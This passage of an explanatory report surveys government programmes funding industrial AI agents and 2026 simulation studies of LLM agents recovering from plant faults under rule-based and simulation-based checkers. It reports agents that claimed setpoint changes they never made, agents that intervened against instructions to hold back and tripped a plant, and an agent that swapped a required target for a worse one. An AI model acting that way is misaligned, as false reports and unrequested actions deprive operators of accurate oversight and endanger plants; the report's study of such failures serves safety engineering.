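CGTN doesn't explain how the ministry counted scenarios, but a provincial plan suggests how it may have done so. The Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu Issues Implementation Plan for “Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing”* (2026) sets a target of about 100 high-level agents by 2027, a tenth of the national total. It also calls for at least 10,000 smart factories to assess their own use of AI. About 5,000 factories at the "advanced" level should reach more than 20% coverage of AI scenarios, and about 100 at the higher "excellence" level should reach more than 50%. If the ministry's national figure rests on similar self-assessments, it was reported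 by factories that have an interest in being graded highly.

Even an honest count of the scenarios that use agents would show little about how much authority those agents have. A factory that uses agents in 14 of its 20 listed scenarios would report 70% whether the agents draft purchase orders and maintenance reports or control the furnaces. The figure also leaves out how often people overrule the agents and how often the agents fail. Outsiders can't check any of this from the published numbers.

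It is unclear whether the factories that CGTN describes use agents. At a textile mill in Taicang, a central AI system monitors more than 500 looms and optimises 128 process parameters in real time, and the weight of the fabric now stays within 1.2% of its target. A car plant in Guangzhou runs more than 600 robots and finishes a vehicle every 53 seconds. The broadcaster doesn't call either system an agent, and older methods such as model predictive control can also optimise process parameters. Some of what officials count as agents may be automation of this kind under a newer name.

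### The United Kingdom's prize for agents

The British programme for agents is much smaller, but outsiders can see more of what it produced. Innovate UK, which funds business innovation, opened a £1 million contest with the UK's technology ministry in October 2025 and set out the rules in *The Agentic AI Pioneers Prize*. The contest covered manufacturing, health and life sciences, and the creative industries. It offered £250,000 for the best entry in each and another £250,000 for the best overall. Entrants received no money during the competition, only mentoring and a chance to apply for computing time.

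The prize was for agents "in design". Innovate UK defined these as systems that take initiative, develop ideas with people, automate tasks and coordinate complex systems to improve the design process. Such an agent might propose the shape of a bracket or the layout of a factory, and engineers can examine the proposal before anyone builds it. They have far more time to catch an error than they would with an agent that writes setpoints to a running reactor.

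Applicants had to address safety at two stages. At the first, they had to describe how one of their earlier agents had proposed, checked and refined its work, "including any guardrails applied". At the second, they had to submit a project report with a section on risks, assurance and explainability, which three independent experts reviewed. Each challenge also had minimum performance metrics. One sample challenge, however, was for an AI system that manages validation and verification, so an agent would help run the checks engineers rely on.

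Singular Machines, a company from Abingdon, won the manufacturing prize with coEngen, a group of agents that coordinate the work of different engineering disciplines through one shared data model. For example, if one agent makes a robot's arm longer, the agent responsible for the motors can immediately work from the new length. Patterson reports in *Industrial AI* that the system designed a six-axis industrial robot in under a minute, a task that typically takes two weeks. The robot then made test components that needed no rework.

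The physical test makes this better evidence than a simulation alone, but it involved only one robot, and Patterson doesn't report how many designs failed or how long engineers spent checking the successful one. If a proper review takes a week, the saving falls from two weeks to one. Patterson is also not a neutral observer, because he works for NCC, one of the research centres that helped set the challenges and mentor the entrants. He acknowledges that the next step is to prove such systems in an industrial setting.

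In August 2026, UKAEA, the UK's national fusion laboratory, announced that the engineering firm Arup had invested in Singular Machines, a company that emerged from the laboratory, and signed a contract to use the coEngen platform. Arup will help test the platform on real engineering work. The laboratory says coEngen keeps engineers "at the centre of decision-making", which suggests that the agent makes proposals and a person approves them.

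The life sciences prize and the overall prize both went to Danu Insights, which therefore took home £500,000, as reported in Startups Magazine's *Innovate UK announces recipients of Agentic AI Pioneers Prize*. Its Digital Twin Builder simulates a biological process and identifies which experiments are worth running. University of Edinburgh's *Informatics-founded startup wins UKRI Agentic AI Pioneers Prize* traces the approach to research there on optimal experimental design. In a common version of that method, the software chooses the experiment d that maximises

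H(θ) − E[ H(θ | y, d) ].

θ stands for the unknown properties of the process, such as how strongly temperature affects a cell culture, and H measures how uncertain the researchers are about them. The second term is the uncertainty they can expect to remain after running experiment d and seeing its result y. The best experiment is the one expected to remove the most uncertainty. If researchers already know how the cells behave at 37 °C, a tenth run at that temperature scores poorly. The calculation relies on the simulated process being roughly right, and a twin that omits an important factor may recommend experiments that never reveal the omission.

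The published accounts don't include a measured result for Danu's system comparable to the one for the robot. They describe the system as helping researchers decide what to do next, so a mistake would probably waste an experiment rather than harm a patient.

David Smith, the government's National Technology Adviser, was less cautious at the award ceremony. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Agentic AI Pioneers Prize Ceremony* quotes him as saying that agents already manage advanced engineering tools "autonomously with remarkable effect". The robot supports part of that claim, but two prize-winning systems are weak evidence about engineering as a whole.

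### The UK plan for AI in factories

The United Kingdom's plan for factories doesn't mention agents. Dungey (2026), in *AI Adoption Plan*, sets out how British manufacturers could move AI from pilot projects into daily production. He wrote it as the government's AI Champion for the sector while chief technology officer of the High Value Manufacturing (HVM) Catapult, a network of industrial research centres.

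HVM Catapult's *National pilot to scale industrial AI adoption and boost manufacturing competitiveness* (2026) reports that three-quarters of manufacturers have tried AI in pilots but that most struggle to go further. Dungey blames old equipment, scattered data, uncertain returns and a lack of trusted places to test, among other things. He accepts that manufacturers have good reason to hesitate, because a failure can affect safety as well as quality and output. He does not think it is enough for AI to perform well "in a lab or a one-off demonstration".

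His answer has three stages. In "Scan", a company gets help to find a use for AI and assess whether it is ready. In "Pilot", it tries the system at a regional test site under realistic conditions. In "Scale", it uses the system across its production. Small firms would get a fast track to standards-compliant products for operational technology, and selected "lighthouse" factories would serve as examples for others.

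The middle stage is the most valuable to a company considering an agent, since few small manufacturers have a spare production line to test software on. The programme would also grow in phases, each depending on the results of the last. As evidence for moving on, Dungey lists productivity, effects on workers, operational value, investment by industry and ease of copying. But he doesn't list a record of incidents or near misses, although one of his five proposed measures is better testing and assurance for safety-critical settings. A pilot could therefore pass on its productivity figures without anyone counting how often an operator had to step in.

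Dungey gives no budget. In the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026), ministers call the sector plans independent and "not formally part of government strategy", although the HVM Catapult described this one as a plan that the government had unveiled. Ministers did announce schemes worth over £200 million for AI adoption across the economy, and they expect the money to support the leading proposals.

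Half of that amount, and the part most relevant to agents, is a £100 million fund for grants to British AI companies and their customers to test advanced tools in "live operational environments". These could be offices or production lines. Tests on a production line would bring publicly funded AI closer to real machinery than the EU's call for agents, whose projects stop at tests in realistic surroundings. The UK government doesn't list safety conditions for the grants in its response. It is separately setting up a consortium to write guidance on AI assurance, and has established a centre at the National Physical Laboratory to develop ways of measuring how well AI systems work.

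### The Genesis Mission in the United States

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads much of the work through its 17 national laboratories. Within ten years, the department wants American scientists and engineers to be twice as productive and their work to have twice the impact. The order, as quoted by the American Institute of Physics, calls for a platform that will "create AI agents to test new hypotheses, automate research workflows, and accelerate scientific breakthroughs".

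The first awards, worth $320 million, followed in December 2025. According to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025), they included 14 projects on robotics, automated laboratories and "autonomous control of large-scale experiments". In March 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) opened another competition, worth $293 million, for work on more than 20 national challenges, including advanced manufacturing, biotechnology and nuclear energy.

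The sums grew much larger in July. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments from more than 15 federal agencies. Skinner, writing for the US innovation policy group SSTI, attributes up to $5 billion to the Energy Department's 278 new projects alone. This looks like a mix-up, because the competition had offered $293 million. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19, so the programme is much further from use in factories than China's.

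The White House lists 18 challenges, and two of them mention agents by name. In one, NASA and the Energy Department will use agents to search 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft. In the other, the military and the nuclear weapons agency will use "agentic workflows" to speed up the design, testing and certification of weapon components, including large metal castings.

This second use is the closest the mission comes to agents in heavy industry, and it includes the testing and certification meant to catch design mistakes, as well as the design itself. If an agent helps to design a casting and also helps to interpret the test results, the same misunderstanding can affect both. Joo and Kim's agents reported setpoint changes that they had never made, which shows why engineers would want the test record to come from a source other than the agents. The announcement specifies "validated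 modeling and simulation", which should help if the validation is independent of the agents.

Other parts of the mission fund autonomy without using the word "agent". The White House wants autonomous laboratories that scientists can run from anywhere in the country, and closed-loop experiments that predict, make and measure new materials, much like those in the EU's second call. As part of this effort, Skinner reports, the National Science Foundation is spending $400 million over four years on 20 "AI-programmable cloud laboratories", or about $20 million each. The scientist who orders an experiment may be far away when a flask overheats, so automatic shutdown and on-site staff become more important.

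The plans for the electricity grid and drug discovery are more conventional and don't mention agents. The Energy Department will use AI and digital twins to improve grid planning and operations, while the health agencies will pool biomedical data to find new treatments and new uses for existing drugs. The standards institute NIST will also work with companies on AI for manufacturing, but the announcement doesn't say whether this involves agents.

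The July announcement contains no safety conditions for agents or autonomous laboratories, and the programme's public aims include a target for productivity but none for reliability. Individual grants may well include safety conditions, and national laboratories have safety rules of their own.

In October 2026, the Department of Energy added 18 projects to the Genesis Mission and put its first-year total at 297, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Twelve of the new projects are second-phase awards. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, puts the second-phase money at $159 million, which would be about $13 million each. In July, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that companies and other partners had separately promised more than $800 million, though part of this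 is computing credits and access to models.

There is a dispute over how much of the federal money is new. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, rejected reports that his office was diverting other research funds to the mission. On 3 December, Dille (2026) reported in *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* that, according to Gil, the department is already deploying agents across its laboratories and working towards a broader network. Connected agents could share results quickly, but they could also pass on errors, and a network makes it more important to control what each agent can access.

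### The programmes compared

Only China counts agents. It also has the most detailed plans for managing them, but it doesn't tie its funding to those plans. The EU attaches the clearest written conditions to its call for laboratories but leaves the key terms undefined. None of the programmes has published a maximum failure rate that agents must meet before they control equipment. The British prize came closest with its minimum performance metrics, but these applied to design tools, where an engineer has time to find a wrong answer.

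| Programme | Money | Target | Authority given to agents | Safety conditions attached to funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU call for agents | €38 million | Two projects that improve autonomy, robustness and reliability | Applicants decide | "Appropriate" validation and monitoring, which applicants define |
| EU call for laboratories | €26.5 million | Self-running laboratories for materials science | Plan, run and analyse experiments, partly or fully alone | Human oversight and a "validated safe pipeline", both undefined |
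| China's "AI + Manufacturing" | No sum given; existing channels | 1,000 high-level agents by 2027 | Up to closed-loop control of machine tools | None stated; grading and registration planned separately |
| UK Agentic AI Pioneers Prize | £1 million | Working agents for design | Propose designs | A report section on risks, assurance and explainability |
| UK manufacturing plan | No budget; may draw on a £200 million package for all sectors | Move AI from pilots into production | Doesn't mention agents | Proposes testing and assurance, but no safety record for moving between phases |
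| US Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion across agencies, for AI in science generally | Double research productivity within a decade | Automate research and help design and test weapon components; separate plans for autonomous laboratories | None in the July announcement; individual grants may differ |

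## How an agent handles a fault in a process plant

The public programmes leave most safety decisions to the people who build each system, so an agent's safety depends largely on its design. A fault that the ordinary controls can't correct tests that design well. Suppose the cooling valve on the example reactor sticks almost closed while the tank is at 80 °C. The reaction keeps giving off heat, and the temperature controller signals the valve to open further, but it doesn't move. If nobody steps in, the temperature rises until the safety instrumented system trips at 110 °C and production stops.

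Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, ran LLM agents on a simulated reactor with almost exactly this fault. Ordinary controllers kept the reactor's feed flow, liquid level and temperature at their setpoints, and the agents could change only those setpoints.

### Detecting the fault

The first step needs no LLM. Monitoring software compares measurements, controller outputs and alarms with records of normal operation. On the example reactor, the clearest sign of a fault would be that little water flows even though the controller signals the valve to open wide.

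Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, looked for such contradictions in a simulated plant with a reactor and a distillation column. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that learns from normal data how the readings move together. The software then calculates

Q = Σ (z_i − ẑ_i)²,

where z_i is a reading, scaled so that it can be compared with the others, and ẑ_i is the value that fits the normal pattern. A second statistic, T², measures how far the plant has moved within the normal pattern. The software confirms a fault when either statistic exceeds its threshold in three samples in a row, taken half a minute apart. In separate tests it confirmed a loss of condenser cooling after 1.5 minutes, but needed 8.5 minutes for a vent valve that lost capacity gradually.

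This step ends with the name of a suspected fault, which may be wrong. Across 20 fault scenarios, a fixed set of rules ranked a true cause first in 14. GPT-5 nano, a small model, did so in 15, and the larger GPT-5 mini did so in 18. All three methods ranked a true cause in their top three in every scenario.

An agent that misdiagnoses a fault can shut a plant down. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested LLMs that controlled setpoints in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used as a research benchmark since 1993. In one run, Claude Sonnet-5, set to low reasoning effort, diagnosed a sticking valve when the fault was in the feed composition. It changed vessel levels four times before it corrected the feed mixture, and the plant shut down automatically seven hours later. At high effort, the same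 model found the right cause and kept the plant running.

Vyas and colleagues assumed that the monitoring software had already located the fault, so their success rates don't cover that step, which is one of the harder parts of the job.

### Plant knowledge and the proposal

The software next looks up the suspected fault in a knowledge graph, a database that stores pieces of equipment and the links between them, such as the cooling valve supplying the jacket. Engineers build the graph from piping diagrams, operating limits and lists of interlocks, which are fixed rules that block or force an action in a dangerous condition. Even the simulated plant in *OperAItor* needed 680 entries and 1,157 links. The search starts from the three most likely faults, the active alarms and the most unusual readings, and follows links one step in each direction. The agent receives only this part of the graph.

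The graph can be out of date, and the search can miss relevant connections. Suppose engineers removed a bypass pipe around the cooling valve last year and nobody updated the drawing. The agent may propose opening the bypass, and a plan checker that relies on the same graph will not catch the error. Or suppose the cooling water also serves a second reactor, two steps away in the graph. A one-step search would miss that link, and the agent could protect the first reactor by depriving the other of cooling water.

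*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes building this graph as the largest cost of deploying such a system. Software can extract some of the information from engineering documents, but people still have to review anything that affects safety. The tutorial treats the work as a one-time cost per plant, which seems optimistic because plants change and the graph has to be updated to match.

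The LLM then receives the current readings, the suspected fault, the extract and the reasons for any earlier rejections, and returns new setpoints. For the stuck valve, the sensible plan is to reduce the feed. If the trickle of water can carry away 40% of the usual heat, the feed has to fall to about 40% of normal, and lower at first because the liquid already in the tank keeps reacting. When Vyas and colleagues simulated a fouled cooling jacket, which also limits cooling, lowering the feed rate brought the temperature back under control.

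An agent could easily make the mistake of lowering the temperature setpoint from 80 to 75 °C. The new setpoint is well within the allowed range, but the change only sends a stuck valve a command to open further.

Models also add steps that the plan does not require. Vyas and colleagues tested their agents on a second simulated plant, which mixes liquids from several tanks. When the plant's main pump was degraded, GPT-4o-mini switched on every device the plan required, but it often switched on the degraded pump as well. In that scenario, 71 of its 184 activations were wrong. A command format that offers the model only the devices allowed by the chosen plan could prevent this.

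How the software presents the readings can matter as much as the model. In one of Alhazmi's scenarios, the operators' target for product composition changed and the agent did nothing, leaving the product 13.6 percentage points off target. The summary it received listed the target and the measurement but not the gap between them. When the gap was added to the summary, the final error fell to 0.2 points.

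### The digital twin and the plan checker

Before the proposed setpoints reach the plant, software copies the plant's current state into a digital twin, adds the fault and the new setpoints, and runs the simulation forward to predict how temperature, pressure and level would change over time. *OperAItor* simulates 30 minutes ahead, and Alhazmi's system simulates six hours ahead.

The prediction is reliable only if the twin matches the plant. If the real valve has stuck at 10% open but the twin has it at 30%, the twin will predict a safe temperature at a feed rate that overheats the real tank. Vyas and colleagues also point out that a twin can test a plan only against faults that someone has already modelled, so it cannot properly test a plan for a new kind of fault.

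The published experiments mostly avoid this problem. The twin in *OperAItor* was an exact copy of the simulated plant. Alhazmi's twin was given the plant's exact starting state and the disturbance under way, information no real twin would have. When Alhazmi withheld that information in a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four scenarios, the share of operating time the agent managed without handing over to an operator fell from 100% to 84.5%.

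The plan checker then tests the proposal with rule-based checks, simulation-based checks or both. Rule-based checks verify that the named equipment exists, the setpoint is in range and no interlock forbids the action. They take almost no time but don't predict how the plant will respond, so the useless change to 75 °C would pass. Simulation-based checks would reject it because the temperature keeps rising in the predicted curves. They are slower, which limits how many attempts the agent gets.

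One checker in *OperAItor*, called ADMIT, combines the two. The agent has to submit a record that cites readings from a trusted log, names the hazard and lists the required procedure steps. Four sets of rules test the record, and an optional fifth test uses the simulation. That test measures how much room is left before a safety limit. For the example reactor, the margin would be

m = (110 − T) / (110 − 80),

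which is 1 at the normal 80 °C and 0 at the trip. The checker rejects a plan if the predicted temperature crosses the limit, or if the smallest margin is more than 0.2 below the margin from doing nothing. On this reactor, 0.2 is worth 6 °C. If the tank would peak at 100 °C with no action, a plan that peaks at 105 °C would therefore pass, even though it brings the plant closer to a trip. Engineers would have to decide whether they can accept that.

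Mathematical proof can strengthen a checker. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a checker based on a Petri net, a diagram of states and permitted transitions. It can guarantee which actions occur, in which order and how often, whatever the LLM writes. For the reactor, it could prevent the feed from restarting before the cooling has returned. But the guarantee doesn't cover the values in a command, so a separate check has to establish whether 40% is a safe feed rate.

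### Carrying out, sending back or falling back

If the plan passes, the software sends the new setpoints to the PLC. If it fails, the software returns the reasons to the LLM for another attempt. A specific reason, such as "predicted peak of 112 °C, 2 °C above the limit", helps the LLM more than a bare refusal. With the cooling valve stuck, GPT-4.1-mini typically needed about two corrections before a plan passed. GPT-4o-mini never produced a passing plan after its first proposal failed.

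The number of retries has to be limited. Vyas and colleagues allowed up to five, after which a fixed, non-AI policy took over. *OperAItor* allowed four proposals in total. If all four were rejected, the system issued no new command with most checkers. The version that relied on the digital twin could still send the best rejected plan if the twin predicted a better result than doing nothing.

When a cooling valve sticks, the temperature keeps rising, so doing nothing is a poor fallback. A better one would stop the feed, keep the stirrer running, open any emergency cooling and alert the operator. Engineers can write that sequence years before a fault, and it works even if the LLM's server is down.

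An agent may run out of time before it runs out of retries. Vyas and colleagues' reactor runs took about 50 seconds on average. In *OperAItor*, the average decision took between 8 and 405 seconds, depending on the model and the checker. If the example reactor heats up by 3 °C a minute, it goes from 80 °C to the trip in ten minutes, and a 405-second decision takes almost seven of those minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while the agent worked, so their results don't include this delay. Alhazmi accounted for it by delaying every accepted action by three minutes.

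The tutorial recommends that the plant log at least each proposal, the information behind it, the checker's verdict and the outcome. It also recommends keeping the model version fixed and replaying recorded faults after every update, because a cloud provider may change a model without notice.

### Success rates in the 2026 studies

With the cooling valve stuck, GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable plan in 10 of 10 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 4 of 10. Vyas and colleagues counted a run as a failure whenever the fixed policy had to take over, so a failure doesn't mean that the simulated reactor overheated. Ten successes are far too few to show high reliability.

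| Study | Simulated plant | Models | Runs | Result | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vyas and colleagues | Reactor, three faults | GPT-4.1-mini; GPT-4o-mini | 30 per model | 28 and 23 successes | 52 and 43 seconds per run |
| Vyas and colleagues | Mixing unit, five faults | The same two | 50 per model | 50 and 41 successes | 31–36 and 33–51 seconds per run |
| Vyas and Mercangöz | Reactor and distillation column, 20 scenarios | GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B | 500 | 5 to 15 plant stops per 20 scenarios | 8–405 seconds per decision |
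| Alhazmi | Tennessee Eastman process, 13 scenarios | Claude Sonnet-5 at two settings, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 156 | 153 runs without a trip | Fixed delay of 3 minutes |

Some faults have no good recovery. Four of the scenarios in *OperAItor* involved a loss of cooling in the condenser, which turns vapour from the top of the distillation column back into liquid. In these scenarios, nearly every pairing of model and checker ended in a plant stop. Vyas and Mercangöz tried the permitted actions one at a time and found none that kept the plant within its limits. A combination of actions might have worked. If none did, the right response was to call for help or shut down in an orderly way. An agent may therefore score well on a stuck valve only because the valve still allowed enough cooling for the plant to recover.

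Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios in *OperAItor* ended in a plant stop, compared with five to eight with an agent. The gap is large partly because nobody was handling the fault in those 18 scenarios. Many of the recoveries came from starting a standby pump after the main one had failed, which a human operator would also do and a short rule could do automatically.

Alhazmi used tougher comparisons. Under basic control, with its more advanced loops switched off, the plant tripped in 15 of 39 runs. It never tripped under the best agents, but it also never tripped under conventional advanced control or a simple script of nine alarm rules. The agents could switch on the advanced loops, so part of their success was choosing to use automation that engineers had already built. The plant also made more product under conventional advanced control, at 1,123 cubic metres per run compared with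 987 to 1,058 under the agents.

The agents did better at explaining what was wrong. Claude Sonnet-5 at high effort ended with the correct diagnosis in 26 of 39 runs, compared with 3 for the script. An operator could use that diagnosis even if the agent had no authority to act.

The agents also often intervened when they should have waited. In 60 of Alhazmi's runs, the ordinary controls could handle everything, but the agents intervened in 40 of them, despite instructions to hold back and a forecast of what would happen if they did. One intervention tripped a plant that would have settled by itself.

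Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, found a similar division on a simulated distillation column. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose new purity targets every five minutes, and model predictive control carried them out. When the column had to reach a new target far from its normal operating point, the total deviation from the desired purity over a run was roughly a third of that under model predictive control alone. When the column had to hold steady against a disturbance, the total was about ten times larger than without the agent. An agent may therefore be useful when a plant has to move to a new operating point, while older methods remain better for keeping it steady.

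### Runs without the checker

The checker made a large difference in some experiments and almost none in others. In *OperAItor*, GPT-5 nano could at first make a new decision every five minutes while a fault lasted. It stopped the plant in nine of 20 scenarios without a checker and in five or six with a rule-based or simulation-based one. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, went from 13 stops to seven with ADMIT's rules. For Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, which acted only when new events occurred, none of the checkers reduced the number of stops, and Qwen's rose from seven to eight with ADMIT's rules. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination once, so a difference of one or two stops may be chance.

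In one run without a checker, GPT-5 nano made the kind of mistake a checker is meant to catch. A drum that collects liquid from the column was leaking, and the model lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drained it faster. The plant stopped at 23 minutes, about half the time it would have taken with no agent. Using the digital twin led to a better plan, which cut the feed and kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

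A second call to the same model, acting as judge, was a poor substitute for a fixed checker. With this judge, stops under frequent decisions rose from 9 to 11 for GPT-5 nano and from 13 to 15 for Llama. The judge approved some harmful plans and rejected some useful ones. If both calls make the same error about the plant, the second adds little protection.

Alhazmi removed the checker from the runs with Claude Sonnet-5 at high effort, and all 39 still avoided a trip. The checker had rejected only three of that model's proposals, all for steps slightly too large. The model could also try out actions in the simulator before proposing them, so it had done much of the checking itself. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single model with a perfect simulator.

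In Alhazmi's other runs, the plant tripped three times with the checker in place. In one of these runs, no action was needed to prevent a trip, but GLM-5.2 made five changes over nearly six hours. The checker had approved each change, but together they set off a slow swing in the liquid levels that emptied a vessel almost seven hours after the last one. A checker that tests one action over six hours can't detect this in advance. It would need to test sequences of actions and compare the plant's actual response with the earlier prediction.

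A checker can also block sensible operation, and it cannot correct every mistake. Rosenthal's agent sometimes replaced the required purity with a worse target. In the worst runs, the checker reduced the total deviation from about 11.5 to 0.77, compared with roughly 0.38 for model predictive control alone, but it could not bring the column back to its proper target. Adding one line to the prompt stopped the agent from changing the target. In a larger series of runs, 534 of the checker's 590 interventions happened because the product specification lay exactly on a safety limit, so the checker blocked even sensible operation. Leaving a margin between the specification and the limit solves this problem.

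On Joo and Kim's real air-handling plant, nobody knows what the rejected commands would have done, because the researchers, sensibly, didn't send them.

### A slow supervisor over a fast controller

These systems share a basic design in which the LLM chooses targets every few minutes and a conventional controller adjusts the plant to meet them, many times a minute or faster. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys this design and sets out what engineers could prove about it.

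They write the LLM's choice as θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal setting and δ is the model's error. If the controller responds smoothly to its settings, a limited error in the setting causes a limited error in the command to the valve. The fast loop also has to be *input-to-state stable*, which means that

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup |d|).

Here x is the plant's distance from its target and d is the disturbance, including the part caused by the LLM. The first term shrinks to zero with time, and the second depends on the largest disturbance so far. So the plant ends up within a band around its target, and the band gets wider as the LLM's errors get larger.

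Other weaknesses of an LLM resemble problems that engineers already know how to handle in controllers connected over unreliable networks. A slow answer amounts to a delay, and a failed call amounts to a lost message, in which case the controller keeps the last setpoint. A plausible but wrong answer is harder to handle because nothing marks it as wrong, so Du and Chan treat it as a disturbance.

They call the result a design template, "not a theorem". Someone still has to show that the LLM's error stays within a known bound, which an LLM doesn't provide by itself. A plan checker can supply one. If it accepts only setpoints between 78 and 82 °C, and the ideal setpoint lies in that range, the error can't exceed 4 °C. The guarantee then comes from the checker and the fast controller, so it would hold for a much worse model too.

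This argument is weaker when the valve sticks, because a proof about the temperature loop normally assumes that the valve responds to commands. With the valve stuck, the loop can't hold any setpoint that needs more cooling, and the proof no longer applies. The design's guarantees are therefore strongest in normal operation, when the plant needs an agent least. To extend them to a fault, engineers would have to prove that the loop stays stable with the broken equipment, or switch to a controller built for that case.

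Some designs add a safety filter between the controller and the equipment. For the reactor, the filter could require

dT/dt ≤ α(110 − T).

With α = 0.1 per minute, the temperature may rise by at most 3 °C a minute at 80 °C, by at most 1 °C a minute at 100 °C, and not at all at 110 °C. The filter makes the smallest change to each command that meets this condition. If the cooling valve is stuck, the filter could still cut the feed. But if the liquid already in the tank gives off more heat than the trickle of water removes, no command will meet the condition and the plant has to rely on its safety system.

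### Learned models inside the fast loop

Du and Chan find that guarantees weaken as a language model gets closer to the fast control loop. They are strongest when the model works offline. LLM4PLC, for example, writes control code that verification tools check before any PLC runs it. Guarantees are weaker when the model acts as a slow supervisor, and weakest when it issues movement commands itself. RT-2, which controls robots this way, comes with essentially no formal guarantee.

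Smaller learned controllers, unlike LLMs, can be fast enough for the quickest loops, and some come with proofs. One approach uses reinforcement learning to train a controller together with a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to stored energy that must keep falling as the plant returns to its target. Another lets model predictive control learn a better model of the plant while the hard limits on temperature and valve position stay fixed. Both methods rely on assumptions about how far the real plant can differ from the model, so a mismatched twin is still a problem, but these assumptions are stated precisely enough for engineers to test.

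Vyas and colleagues suggest preparing responses in advance for processes where a fault must be handled within milliseconds. An LLM could help engineers develop those responses, and ordinary software would then select one when the fault occurs.

### Evidence from working plants

All the fault-recovery results above come from simulations, although the simulated mixing unit copies real laboratory equipment at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg. Alhazmi, who works at a technology centre of the Saudi chemical company SABIC, reports no physical trial and no comparison with human operators.

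The best measured results on real equipment are still Joo and Kim's 14 runs, in which the agents made ordinary adjustments to an air-handling plant. These runs show that an LLM can choose setpoints for a slow physical process, but they provide little evidence of how an agent would handle a chemical reactor with a broken valve, where it has less time and a bad choice has worse consequences. Xia, whose Stuttgart prototypes join LLM agents to digital twins, also concludes that people still need to intervene in safety-critical conditions.

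In 2022 Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of control systems, and the chemical company JSR announced that a controller trained by reinforcement learning, not an LLM, had run a distillation column in a working chemical plant for 35 days. This is the companies' own account of a product that one of them sells. It is evidence that a learned controller can run real equipment for weeks, but not that an LLM agent can recover from a fault. The figures that Chinese state media report from textile mills and car plants are weaker evidence, because it isn't clear that those systems are agents.

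A result can still be useful despite commercial interests if outsiders can check it. The laboratory behind *OperAItor* receives money from ABB, another large supplier of automation, but it has published the simulator, the code and the records of every run. Anyone can therefore look up which plan failed and why, which is rarely possible with factory announcements.

Comparisons between plants would also need a common format for recording what an agent proposed and why a checker accepted or refused it. *ADMITBench* (2026) offers one and demonstrates it in two example settings, but has not yet shown that it works across plants and suppliers that developed their systems independently.

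## How agents are used in energy and climate work

In the reactor experiments, the agents had minutes to respond when a cooling valve stuck. On a power grid, the time available ranges from milliseconds after a short circuit to the decade it can take to plan and build a new line. The time available matters for safety because it limits who can check an agent's decision before it takes effect.

| Time available | Task | Who or what does it now | Authority of agents |
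|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Disconnecting a faulty line | Relays that follow fixed rules | None |
| Seconds to minutes | Matching supply and demand | Automatic reserves, then operators | None over the fastest reserves |
| Minutes | Cooling buildings and data centres | Fixed rules, sometimes learned controllers | Learned controllers act alone within limits |
| Minutes to hours | Restoring power after a fault | Operators and restoration software | LLM agents act behind a checker in simulations |
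| Hours | Trading and shifting demand | Trading software, timers and people | LLM agents act alone in simulated homes |
| Days to years | Maintenance and planning | Engineers with simulation software | LLM agents advise, in tests |

### Protection and balancing

When a tree falls on a power line, the current surges, a relay detects it, and a circuit breaker disconnects the line, usually within about a tenth of a second. An LLM agent needs seconds for each decision, so it is far too slow to do this. It could still cause harm indirectly, for instance if it helped an engineer calculate the relay's settings months earlier and got one wrong.

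Supply also has to match demand at every moment. If a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down slightly and the grid's frequency drops below 50 Hz. The first reserves follow a simple, fixed rule, adding power in proportion to the drop, and in continental Europe they must respond fully within 30 seconds. Slower reserves take over during the following minutes. An LLM agent could decide how much battery capacity to hold in reserve for the next hour, but the response would still have to follow the fixed rule.

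### Learned control of cooling

The best field evidence comes from trials on cooling systems, where temperatures change slowly and control can revert to the old rules at any time. Most of the controllers in these trials contain no language model, although some of their developers call them agents.

In 2016, Google began using an AI system that recommended cooling settings to its data-centre operators. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and asked whether the system could achieve similar savings without them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the version that followed. Every five minutes, it reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different settings would affect energy use, discards those with low-confidence predictions and sends the best of the rest to the data centre. The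 local control system then checks them against its own limits. If the AI system breaks a safety limit, the plant automatically goes to a neutral state. Operators can also return to the old rules at any time.

Google reports that the saving grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. It compared the system with past performance, so changes in weather or equipment may account for part of the saving.

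In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) compared a learned controller with the existing rules at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The two alternated daily for three months at each site. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers discarded the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

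At each step, this controller sampled about 100,000 combinations of settings. Several neural networks predicted the energy use and the future sensor readings for each combination, and the controller kept only those for which

μ + ασ ≤ u.

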